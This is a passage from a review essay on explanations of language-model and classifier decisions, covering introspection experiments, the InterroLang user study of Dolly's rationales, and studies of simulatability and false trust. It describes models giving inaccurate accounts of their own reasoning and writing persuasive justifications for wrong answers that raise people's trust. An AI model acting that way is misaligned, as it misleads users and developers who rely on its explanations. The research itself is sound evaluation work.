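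In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues later found moderate detection rates and no false positives across a variety of prompts. But Singh and colleagues conclude that models may only detect that something is unusual. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often labeled these trials as injections too. Even when "manipulated prompt" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably tell these trials from injections. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, because outsiders cannot inject anything into them.

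*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that models can detect an injection without reliably identifying what was injected. That would be a serious limitation in an explainer, since a rationale has to identify which feature of the text mattered.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, show that a correct report about a model's internal state may be easy to produce. They disturbed the activations of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on one of nine sentences and asked it which sentence they had changed. The model was right 89.6% of the time in the most favorable setting and 37.7% when the change was made six layers later. A simple linear classifier reading the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time in the favorable setting. When the classifier read activations from a network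 with random weights, it was still right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. The location of the disturbance was easy to read from the activations, and a model that can report it may be unable to report why it chose a label.

Training can improve such reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular internal features of Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, and Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. But closely related models did as well as the copy. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored 77.0. Similarity to the target therefore seems to matter more than being the same model. The researchers also fed each feature directly into the model explaining it, so that model did not have to identify which features had influenced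 an answer.

### When reports about decisions become accurate

The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues comes closest to the case of a classifier that explains itself. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for invented characters, each with hidden preferences. "Gregor Samsa", for example, might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The training data contained only the choices. The researchers drew the preferences at random, so the model could not guess them from common sense.

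After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose well, but the correlation between the weights implied by its choices and the weights it reported was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, its choices were somewhat better and the correlation had risen to 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well without learning to describe their choices accurately, and the reports of two of them ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

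The researchers next built 32 pairs of models that made good choices for the same character. In each pair, one model's reports correlated above 0.9 with its choices, while the other's correlated below 0.3. The models that reported accurately used more similar parts of the network for choosing and reporting than the others did. Like classifiers A and B, the models in each pair behave alike but work differently inside. They also count against the model assumption, that models with similar predictions reason similarly.

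Sarkar's claim that a model cannot describe how it decides is therefore too strong as a general rule. But two models can make almost the same decisions while one reports accurately how it decides and the other does not, and a reader cannot tell from a report's wording whether it is accurate.

### Acting on a self-explanation

Because of this uncertainty, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh, not as accounts of how a model reached its answer. In medicine, for example, a language model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Sarkar similarly suggests that a system could state that it cannot explain its own behavior and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

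Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that usefulness cannot replace faithfulness. The two positions can largely be reconciled by considering what the person will use the explanation for. A doctor can check an argument about a patient against the patient's records without knowing anything about the model. Likewise, a moderator deciding whether to remove "she is ugly" can judge for herself whether the sentence insults someone, whichever classifier flagged it. But a developer who believes the same rationale about classifier A will wrongly conclude that it recognizes insults, and will leave it flagging harmless uses of the word, such as "ugly defeat".

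## The user study that found high simulatability for Dolly's rationales

Feldhus and colleagues tested InterroLang in a user study with a rating task and a simulation task. In the rating task, students tried the tool and judged its replies. In the simulation task, participants read explanations and guessed which label the classifier had given. When the explanations they used included a rationale by Dolly, they guessed correctly 94.74% of the time, the highest rate for any type of explanation in the tool.

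### Ten students rate the replies

The ten students had backgrounds in computational linguistics and computer science. All worked as research assistants at the researchers' institute, and none had used the three classifiers before. They tried each dataset in turn and marked the tool's replies as positive or negative for correctness, helpfulness and satisfaction. The printed instructions do not define these three terms. The task produced 1,449 turns of dialogue. The researchers weighted each student equally in the averages, regardless of how many replies the student had rated.

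The table shows the percentage of positive ratings for each type of explanation. "Feature importance" is the researchers' name for feature attribution. "Augmentation" means a version of the text in which a program has swapped some words for similar ones, which is meant to keep the label the same.

| Type of reply | Correctness | Helpfulness | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 62.07 | 62.50 | 65.45 |
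| Augmentation | 62.50 | 52.17 | 60.00 |
| Similar examples | 53.57 | 45.61 | 62.50 |
| Feature importance | 55.88 | 42.25 | 50.00 |
| Adversarial example | 61.90 | 40.00 | 37.50 |
| Feature importance across the dataset | 50.00 | 50.00 | 31.32 |
| Counterfactual | 40.00 | 27.03 | 21.62 |

Rationales did best on average, beating feature importance by about 6 percentage points for correctness but 20 for helpfulness. Counterfactuals came last, which the researchers attributed to Polyjuice often failing to find any edit that changed the label. The students gave their highest ratings to replies that did not explain a prediction. Descriptions of the dataset got 87% to 90% positive ratings, and replies about the classifier's mistakes got 69% to 81%.

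The correctness ratings don't measure whether the rationales were faithful. Students could judge whether a rationale suited the text and the label, but they couldn't directly compare it with what the classifier had computed. The ratings were also low for simpler replies, with only 56.41% positive for counting examples and 52.94% for displaying an example from the dataset. A program rarely gets such things wrong, so the students were probably marking down replies where InterroLang had misunderstood their question. Some of the negative ratings for rationales may have the same cause.

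After trying a dataset, the students also rated the whole conversation on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.5 for satisfaction to 3.6 for correctness, both on BoolQ. Eleven of the 12 averages were within half a point of the scale's midpoint, though Feldhus and colleagues describe the overall impressions as positive. They acknowledge that satisfaction was low and suggest that the replies may have contained too much information at once or left too much out.

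### Six people guess the classifier's label

Four of the paper's authors and two students from the rating task took part in the simulation task. Each person received nine randomly chosen texts, three from each dataset, for a total of 54 guesses. Participants entered their guesses in a shared spreadsheet, so the researchers gave everyone different texts to keep them from seeing one another's answers.

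For each text, the participant shuffled a list of six explanation types and asked InterroLang for the first one on the list. If the tool misread the request, the participant had to ignore the reply and ask again. After each explanation, the participant could guess the classifier's label or request the next type, up to all six. A guess was correct if it matched the classifier's label, even if that label was wrong.

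After guessing, the participant rated each type of explanation 1 for helpful, −1 for not helpful or 0 for unused. The researchers left the zeros out of their calculations. For one type of explanation, let $n$ be the number of remaining ratings. For the $i$-th of these, let $r_i$ be the rating, $\tilde{y}_i$ the participant's guess and $\hat{y}_i$ the classifier's label. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false.

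Simulation accuracy is the share of guesses that matched the classifier's label:

$$\text{Sim(all)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

The helpfulness ratio is the share of ratings that were positive:

$$\text{Helpfulness ratio} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i = 1]$$

The researchers also calculated simulation accuracy for only those cases where the participant had found the explanation helpful:

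$$\text{Sim}(t=1) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_i = \hat{y}_i]\;\mathbf{1}[r_i = 1]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i = 1]}$$

The last measure is the average number of turns a participant needed before guessing.

Suppose a participant reads a tweet, looks at similar examples, a counterfactual and a rationale, and then correctly guesses "offensive". She rates the rationale helpful and the other two unhelpful. All three types get credit for a correct guess in Sim(all), but only the rationale gets credit in Sim(t=1). The three types she never requested get a 0 and do not count.

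These are the results, with all columns except the last in percent:

| Type of explanation | Helpfulness ratio | Sim(all) | Sim(t=1) | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 68.42 | 94.74 | 100.00 | 3.70 |
| Local feature importance (words) | 82.86 | 91.43 | 93.10 | 3.85 |
| Sentence feature importance | 60.00 | 90.00 | 94.44 | 3.84 |
| Similar examples | 61.54 | 88.46 | 87.50 | 4.00 |
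| Counterfactual | 25.00 | 85.00 | 80.00 | 4.14 |
| Adversarial example | 56.00 | 84.00 | 85.71 | 4.00 |

Rationales had the highest accuracy on both measures and the fewest turns. However, participants found them helpful less often than word-level feature importance (68.42% against 82.86%). In the rating task, though, rationales scored much higher on helpfulness. The tasks may have led people to judge different things. A student exploring the tool may value a readable sentence, while someone trying to work out a label may want to see which words mattered. Hong and Roth caution more generally that explanations that improve predictions of a model's behavior can still differ in how faithful or helpful they are.

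### How many guesses the percentages represent

Feldhus and colleagues do not report how many guesses each percentage is based on. The counts and intervals below are new calculations from their results table.

With at most 54 guesses, 94.74% must be 18 correct out of 19 or 36 out of 38. The other two percentages for rationales fit either total, so participants found 13 of 19 or 26 of 38 rationales helpful and guessed correctly each time they did. For word-level feature importance, the only possible count is 32 correct out of 35.

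A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying accuracy, and it works reasonably well for small samples and for percentages close to 100. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed share of correct guesses out of $n$, and $z = 1.96$, the limits are:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Type of explanation | Correct guesses | 95% interval |
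|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale, if $n = 19$ | 18 | 75.4% to 99.1% |
| Free-text rationale, if $n = 38$ | 36 | 82.7% to 98.5% |
| Local feature importance | 32 of 35 | 77.6% to 97.0% |
| Sentence feature importance | 27 of 30 | 74.4% to 96.5% |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the study does not show that rationales helped people predict labels better than feature importance did. If there were 19 guesses, one more mistake would have lowered the score for rationales to 89.5%, below both kinds of feature importance. The perfect score for helpful rationales is also uncertain, since the interval starts at 77.2% for 13 correct guesses out of 13 and at 87.1% for 26 out of 26.

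These intervals understate the uncertainty because the formula treats every guess as independent, but all the guesses came from six people. Someone who was good at the task would have raised the scores of every explanation they used.

### One guess, several explanations

The simulation task produced 188 dialogue turns, or about 3.5 per guess, so a participant who saw a rationale had usually seen other explanations too before guessing. The scores do not separate their effects. If a participant worked out the label from the highlighted words and then glanced at a rationale before guessing, the rationale got the same credit as the highlights.

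Counterfactuals show how much this matters. Participants found them helpful only a quarter of the time, yet guessed correctly in 85% of the cases where they had used one. They did slightly better when they found the counterfactual unhelpful, with 13 correct guesses out of 15, than when they found it helpful, with 4 out of 5. (Both pairs of numbers may be twice as large, but the percentages are the same.)

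By the same calculation, participants who found an explanation unhelpful still guessed correctly between 82% and 90% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. For rationales the figure was 83%, or 5 out of 6 if there were 19 guesses. An explanation that a participant found unhelpful probably didn't contribute much, so most of these correct guesses must have come from other explanations or from reading the text.

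The average number of turns has a similar problem. If someone looked at all six explanations for a text, that text counts towards all six averages, but if they guessed after one explanation, it counts towards only one. This raises every average and makes the averages more alike. The average of 3.70 for rationales suggests that they may have let people decide sooner, but the next-lowest average is only 0.14 turns higher.

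### What people could have guessed without explanations

Nobody in the study guessed labels from the texts alone. Without that comparison, there is no way to calculate the simulatability gain, which is the difference that the explanations made.

The classifiers' accuracy suggests roughly what the missing figure might have been. The BoolQ classifier labels 72.11% of texts correctly and the OLID classifier 81.42%, so a person who always knew the right answer would agree with them that often. For DailyDialog the researchers give only an F1 score, 68.7%. If accuracy was close to that score, such a person would match the classifiers on about 74% of texts across the three datasets. That would be 14 correct guesses out of 19, compared with 18 for participants who used a rationale.

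So the explanations may well have helped, but the apparent benefit is about four guesses, or eight if there were 38. The estimate could also be off in either direction. Real readers make mistakes, especially on DailyDialog, where they have to tell a commissive from a directive. But a confusing text may mislead a person and a classifier in the same way, and then the person's mistake counts as a correct guess.

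Language models can predict some of a classifier's mistakes without seeing any explanations. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), including Feldhus and Wang, who worked on InterroLang, showed this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They asked language models to predict classifiers' labels on sets of texts where half of those labels were wrong, so a model that always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%. Given only a description of the task and the names of the labels, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, which required reproducing at least 40% of the classifiers' errors. People may share a classifier's errors less often than another language model does, but the result shows why a high simulatability score should be compared with the score people get without explanations.

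### Dolly already knew the answer

Dolly's prompt contained the label that participants had to guess, so its rationales were likely to reveal that label. The rationale about body shaming, for example, reveals it without using the word "offensive".

This helps participants most when the classifier is wrong. For example, the classifier might answer "no" when asked whether a bridge opened before 1940, even though the BoolQ passage gives the opening year as 1932. Dolly has to defend that answer, and might write that the bridge opened after the war. A participant can see that this is false but also that it supports "no", so she guesses the classifier's label correctly. She has learned that the classifier made a mistake, but nothing about why.

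The four authors were especially well placed to make this inference because they knew how the tool worked. An ordinary user might have assumed the rationale was confused and trusted the passage instead.

The same problem could have affected some of the other explanations. In the sample conversation about interstates, InterroLang's reply to a request for an adversarial example shows the classifier's original label and its confidence. Feldhus and colleagues say the label is not shown in the simulation task, so they presumably hid this part of the reply. Participants' accuracy of 84% with adversarial examples also suggests that they could not just read off the answer. Hiding the label is much harder with a rationale, because the whole sentence is an argument for that label.

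Participants also guessed the label of the same text that the rationale explained, so they only needed to recognize which label Dolly was defending. They did not need to understand how the classifier would treat another text. The insult rationale for "she is ugly" would lead to a correct guess even for classifier A, which only checks for the word "ugly".

Predicting labels for new texts is much harder. Feldhus and colleagues name *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) as one of the main influences on their study design. In that experiment, people could edit texts during a training phase and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. When they then had to predict the model's output on unseen texts, they did only slightly better than random guessing, and access to explanations did not improve their accuracy.

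The simulation score is still useful for checking whether Dolly did what its prompt asked. If participants had often guessed the wrong label after reading its rationales, that would have suggested that Dolly was arguing for the wrong label or writing too vaguely to support either one. The results show little sign of this, which is reassuring for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters that often had to justify mistakes.

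### The researchers' own conclusions

Feldhus and colleagues say the simulation task provides first evidence on how to combine different types of explanation. They conclude that rationales helped users most, and that feature importance was more useful in this task than the earlier ratings had suggested. In the slides for their talk, however, they rank feature attribution as most useful and rationales second. The results support either ranking, depending on whether accuracy or the helpfulness ratio counts for more.

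The researchers' main conclusion is that people need more than one explanation, as they found very few cases where a single one was enough. They think rationales and feature importance help users form a hypothesis about the classifier, which counterfactuals and adversarial examples then let them check. For instance, if a rationale attributes a label to insults, a user could look for an edit that removes the insults and see whether the label changes. This is a sensible way to use a rationale that may be false, because the user sees how the actual classifier labels the edited text. But the study did not test whether people who worked this way made better guesses. The explanations appeared in random order, so a participant might see the counterfactual before forming a hypothesis.

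The researchers also warn that explanations sometimes created false trust and led participants to predict a different label from the classifier's. They base this on cases where a participant found an explanation helpful but guessed wrong. The percentages imply 2 such cases out of 29 for word-level feature importance, 1 out of 18 for sentence-level feature importance, and none for rationales. This favors rationales, but a participant who guesses wrong after seeing several explanations may have been misled by any of them, or by the text itself.

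False trust can also take a form that this task would not detect. If a participant read that the classifier had flagged a tweet for its insults and guessed "offensive", her guess would count as a success even if she now had a false belief about how the classifier worked. The researchers did not ask participants what they thought the classifier had based its label on.

The abstract makes a stronger claim, that users could predict the classifier's output more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation. The simulation task cannot establish this because the researchers did not assign anyone to see only one explanation. Participants decided when to stop, and probably stopped sooner on easy texts, so even a table of accuracy by number of explanations would not have separated the benefit of more explanations from the difficulty of the texts.

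Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, made a fairer comparison. They gave two groups the same classifier and the same available explanations, and randomly varied only the format. One group chose questions in a chat window, and the other read all the answers in a report.

The analysis covered 107 people, who predicted whether a model would put a person's income above or below $50,000. Both groups did about equally well before seeing explanations, but afterwards the chat group predicted the model's output significantly better. This supports the idea that choosing one's own questions helps, at least when the model uses tabular data and the explanations were not written by a language model.

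Mindlin and colleagues also criticize the InterroLang study for relying on qualitative evaluation. This is not quite fair, since the simulation task measured how often people predicted the label. But participants in Mindlin and colleagues' study made predictions before and after seeing explanations, while InterroLang participants made only one guess per text, with at least one explanation already shown.

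## Other studies with people: prediction, ratings and decisions

InterroLang asked participants to guess the label of the same text that a rationale explained, and did not measure how well they would have done without explanations. Hase and Bansal's earlier test, from 2020, avoids both problems, and later studies of free-text explanations build on it.

### A prediction test with a baseline

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the text half of the study, the students predicted the output of a neural network that labels excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. The network is right about 81% of the time.

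In the forward test, students studied 16 reviews, each with its correct label and the network's prediction, and then predicted the network's output on 16 or 32 new reviews. Next, they studied the original 16 again, this time with explanations, and made a second round of predictions for the same new reviews. The first round served as the baseline. The counterfactual test used edited reviews and also had one round of predictions before the explanations and one after.

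In the forward test, the network was wrong on half of the reviews, so a student who always chose the correct sentiment would have scored only 50%. In the InterroLang study, the same strategy would have scored roughly 74%. The students also had to make a prediction for every item. Letting them skip items would have inflated the score of a method that gives clear explanations for only a few inputs.

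None of the five explanation methods writes free text. These are the results for film reviews, with both tests combined:

| Method | What the student sees | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | words with estimated weights | +1.0 (±9.6) | 4.78 |
| Anchor | words that make the prediction very likely | +1.7 (±9.4) | 3.86 |
| Prototype | a similar review and the important words | +3.7 (±9.7) | 4.45 |
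| Decision boundary | a series of edits that flips the prediction | −1.9 (±13.3) | 3.85 |
| Composite | all four together | +3.8 (±11.1) | 4.47 |

Without explanations, the students predicted 62.7% of the outputs correctly. Explanations did not change this accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the study could have missed a real gain of 10 points. The test can detect a helpful explanation, since LIME raised accuracy by 11 points when students instead predicted the outputs of a model that predicts people's incomes from tabular data.

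One of the failures applies to free-text rationales too. The network labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. When three words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary", its prediction flipped to negative. After seeing explanations, students predicted the new label correctly in only 7 of 13 responses. Anchor had identified "bittersweet" as enough for a positive prediction, but students couldn't infer from this what the network would predict without the word. They would have the same problem with a rationale such as "The reviewer finds the film bittersweet and rich".

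### Predicting GPT-4's answers

Hong and Roth ran a counterfactual test on free-text self-explanations in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), which came out before their comparison of different kinds of explanation. GPT-4 answered 50 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset whose questions leave out facts needed to answer them. It explained its answers with a chain of thought and with a post-hoc rationale.

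The researchers paired each question with seven changed versions. Three language models each wrote one version. The other four came from specific edits: adding a hypothetical condition, adding background facts, replacing a key term with a synonym or a broader term, and weakening or strengthening a word such as "all".

The 28 volunteers were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level. Most used language models frequently, but only two knew explainable AI in depth. In the first round, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and a changed question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down their reasons. In the second round, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The instructions were to predict what GPT-4 would answer even if they thought it was wrong, and to choose yes or no even if they were guessing.

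For example, GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. The changed question adds the condition that the Oscars have the size, shape and weight of standard pins. GPT-4's explanation mentions the difference in shape and weight, which suggests that its answer would change to "yes". But it also mentions that the game would damage the Oscars and that they are awards for acting, which are both still true. A reader could use the explanation to support either prediction.

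The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

| Changed question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| Hypothetical condition | 36 | 40 |
| Background facts | 76 | 82 |
| Replaced term | 76 | 80 |
| Weaker or stronger word | 82 | 84 |
| All questions | 61.4 | 63.4 |

Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The volunteers therefore became much more confident while predicting only slightly better.

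Even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain. Hong and Roth evaluated 100 questions of each type, so the overall gain is about 14 correct predictions out of 700. They report no significance test for it. A new calculation that treats the two rounds as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the gain of about −3 to +7 percentage points. The true interval may be narrower because both rounds used the same questions. Accuracy fell for one type of question and stayed the same for another, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent.

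The volunteers' written reasons help explain the uneven results. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the changed question. One explanation mentioned that government programs provide free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer correctly predicted from this how GPT-4 would answer whether students are guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a convincing detail led people away from a correct first guess. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

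Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models, and explanations seemed to help them far more than they helped people. Accuracy rose by about 0.30 on average for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and by about 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to make a prediction, which the volunteers could not, and each refusal counted as an error. Their accuracy is therefore a product of two numbers:

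$$\text{overall accuracy} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{accuracy on those questions}$$

On the changed questions that GPT-4 wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo's overall accuracy was $0.590 \times 0.818 = 0.483$ without GPT-4's post-hoc explanations and $0.906 \times 0.884 = 0.801$ with them. In each product, the first number is the share of questions it answered and the second is its accuracy on those questions. Answering more questions at the same accuracy would have produced about 0.26 of the 0.32 increase.

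The explanations did give the judge some information. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its accuracy would still have risen by about 0.16. That is only half the reported gain, which shows why Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every item. The model judges also made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, so their gains are weak evidence of how much explanations help people.

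### Ratings and usefulness

Asking people how good an explanation is takes less work than running a simulation test. Hase and Bansal's students rated whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, LIME got the highest average rating, although it barely changed accuracy. In the counterfactual test on reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The data are compatible with either no relationship or a modest one between ratings and correct predictions.

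Kunz and colleagues similarly found, in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (2022), that people's ratings of free-text explanations did not track how useful the explanations were to a model.

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured whether rationales help people answer questions correctly. Crowdworkers answered a question, read a rationale that a language model had written for its own answer, and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer. They called a rationale useful if the answer changed from wrong to right, and not useful if the answer was wrong after people read it. If the answer was right both times, they labelled the rationale unsure because they could not tell whether it had helped.

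| Dataset | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.8% | 35.0% | 47.2% |
| OBQA, elementary science | 15.3% | 54.9% | 29.9% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the rationales are far from satisfactory. But under their definition, a rationale can count as useful only if people first got the question wrong. On StrategyQA, people did so in at most 52.8% of cases, including those with useful rationales and those without. They therefore corrected at least a third of their initial wrong answers. Some might have done so without a rationale, after looking at the question again.

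The three models in the study, GPT-3 and two versions of T5, are also old and weak by current standards. T5-Large, the most accurate of the three on StrategyQA, produced the smallest share of useful rationales and the largest share of not useful ones. Similarity to a human-written rationale was almost unrelated to usefulness. Human judgments of specific qualities, such as whether a rationale was factual or added new information, also did not predict usefulness well when the researchers considered them one or two at a time.

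People were also better at answering related questions after reading useful rationales, but unhelpful ones could mislead them. For example, a rationale about whether the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland gives their areas as 68 and 85 acres, so a reader can also answer whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. Joshi and colleagues developed an automatic score that measures whether a rationale helps a language model answer such questions. Training with the score as a reward increased the number of useful rationales by 2% and reduced the number of misleading ones by 4%.

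A rationale can be useful in this way without being true. One of the study's useful rationales addressed whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dates the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, and Capone's birth to 1888. Readers who believed the false date would still have concluded, correctly, that he could have read the works. The study tested people's own answers to the question, not their predictions of the model's answers, so it gives no direct evidence about faithfulness.

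### Rationales for wrong answers

The study closest to Dolly's case is *Characterizing Large Language Models as Rationalizers of Knowledge-intensive Tasks* (Mishra, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 wrote rationales for the answers of another model, QAGNN. QAGNN answers multiple-choice questions with the help of a knowledge graph. The prompt contained the question, QAGNN's answer and related facts from the graph. GPT-3.5 had to support that answer and argue against the other choices, even if QAGNN was wrong.

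Mishra and colleagues use "faithful rationalization" to mean only that the rationale supports QAGNN's answer. GPT-3.5 received facts that QAGNN could have used, but no indication of which ones had influenced the answer.

When the answers were correct, crowdworkers mostly preferred GPT-3.5's rationales to human-written ones. In a preliminary study with experts, however, rationales for wrong answers reduced trust in the rationales. The researchers therefore had a language model review each answer before GPT-3.5 explained it, which filtered out up to 58% of the wrong answers on one dataset and 71% on another. This filter may help someone who wants correct answers, but a developer looking for QAGNN's mistakes would want to see the wrong answers it removes.

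Losing trust is a sensible reaction to a rationale that defends a mistake, but readers first have to notice the mistake. Ajwani and colleagues, cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues, use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this effect with common-sense questions, which people can judge for themselves. They took the correct answer and one wrong answer from each of 100 multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o wrote an argument for and against each answer. Crowdworkers read one or both arguments, then rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The researchers compared these 3,000 ratings with earlier ratings of the same answers made without arguments.

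| Argument shown | Wrong answers, social questions | Wrong answers, general questions | Correct answers, social questions | Correct answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | +0.47 | +0.45 | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Against | −0.49 | −0.45 | −1.39 | −1.08 |
| Both | +0.05 | −0.17 | −0.75 | −0.65 |

Arguments for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. Surprisingly, arguments for a correct answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers may conclude that it is merely plausible. Correct answers still rated higher on average, but on social questions the two effects together reduced the average gap from 1.76 points to 1.03.

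In this study, GPT-4o argued for or against whichever answer the researchers assigned, rather than explaining its own predictions. Dolly similarly had to defend whatever label the classifier gave. The researchers chose GPT-4o because its arguments won the most votes in a small preliminary comparison, so a typical model may be less persuasive.

### How much people trust a wrong answer

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) used harder questions, from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each of 205 participants saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were correct and 30 were wrong. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the explanations and had to justify each answer, whether it was correct or not. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they mainly based it on.

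Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. In these cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, not a statistically significant difference. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, they trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones (4.47 against 5.76).

Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on a plausible explanation cannot tell that the answer is wrong. But their comparison exaggerates the effect because participants chose what to rely on. Someone who spots an error will probably say she used her own knowledge, so the errors left in the group that relied on explanations are mostly ones people missed. Across all cases, people trusted correct answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones.

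Trust also depended on how difficult the question was. On easy questions, average trust was 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for correct ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than correct ones. This may be why the experts in Mishra and colleagues' study lost trust while many of Fan and colleagues' participants did not, since common-sense and elementary science questions are easier to check than questions about medicine.

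None of the participants saw answers without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of their trust came from the explanations. Fan and colleagues also discarded the explanations that a language model had scored as least trustworthy. The rest were probably more convincing than an ordinary sample.

### Accepting or rejecting an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to decide whether the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. One group saw no explanations. The participants were high school graduates who knew some science but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

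The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Some saw R1's reasoning (the text it generated before answering) or a summary of it. Others saw a post-hoc explanation by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which either supported the answer or gave arguments on both sides.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
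| Explanation supporting the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Supporting explanations made people slightly more likely to accept wrong answers, while arguments on both sides made them slightly less likely to. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between any group and the one without explanations has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, by a new calculation. The increases in acceptance of correct answers are larger, but they only just exceed their margins of error, which were calculated as if every judgment were independent even though each person made several.

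The paper's abstract calls both reasoning and post-hoc explanations persuasive but not informative, because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The results do not support this for R1's full reasoning, which raised acceptance of correct answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged.

Whether the supporting explanations did harm depends on the measure. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

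$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

By this measure, false trust was 47.3% without explanations and 43.9% with supporting ones. People accepted more wrong answers with the explanations, but also many more correct ones. That could be a good trade for a student checking homework but a bad one for a doctor, because a wrong answer would do much more harm to a patient. False trust was lowest, at 40.9%, when people saw arguments on both sides. This gives tentative support to the proposal by Sarkar and by Herrewijnen and colleagues that people should treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh.

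Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for the supporting explanations but only 56.5% of the time for R1's full reasoning. Yet V3 wrote the supporting explanations after R1 had answered, with no access to how R1 had reached its answer.

### If another model had given the answers

V3's supporting explanations, like Dolly's rationales, would fit any model that gave the same answers. People's reactions to them therefore measure how persuasive the explanations are, not whether they describe R1. The same is true of Fan and colleagues' trust ratings. Palta and colleagues' study did not involve a model's prediction.

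The results of Hong and Roth's test depend more on the model that gave the answers. If a model had answered the original questions as GPT-4 did but the changed ones differently, the same explanations would have scored differently. Even so, the volunteer's correct prediction of GPT-4's answer about school lunches showed only that the explanation fitted one more answer. GPT-4 could have reached both answers without using the rule about eligible students.

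## Language models in place of human observers, and the problem of label leakage

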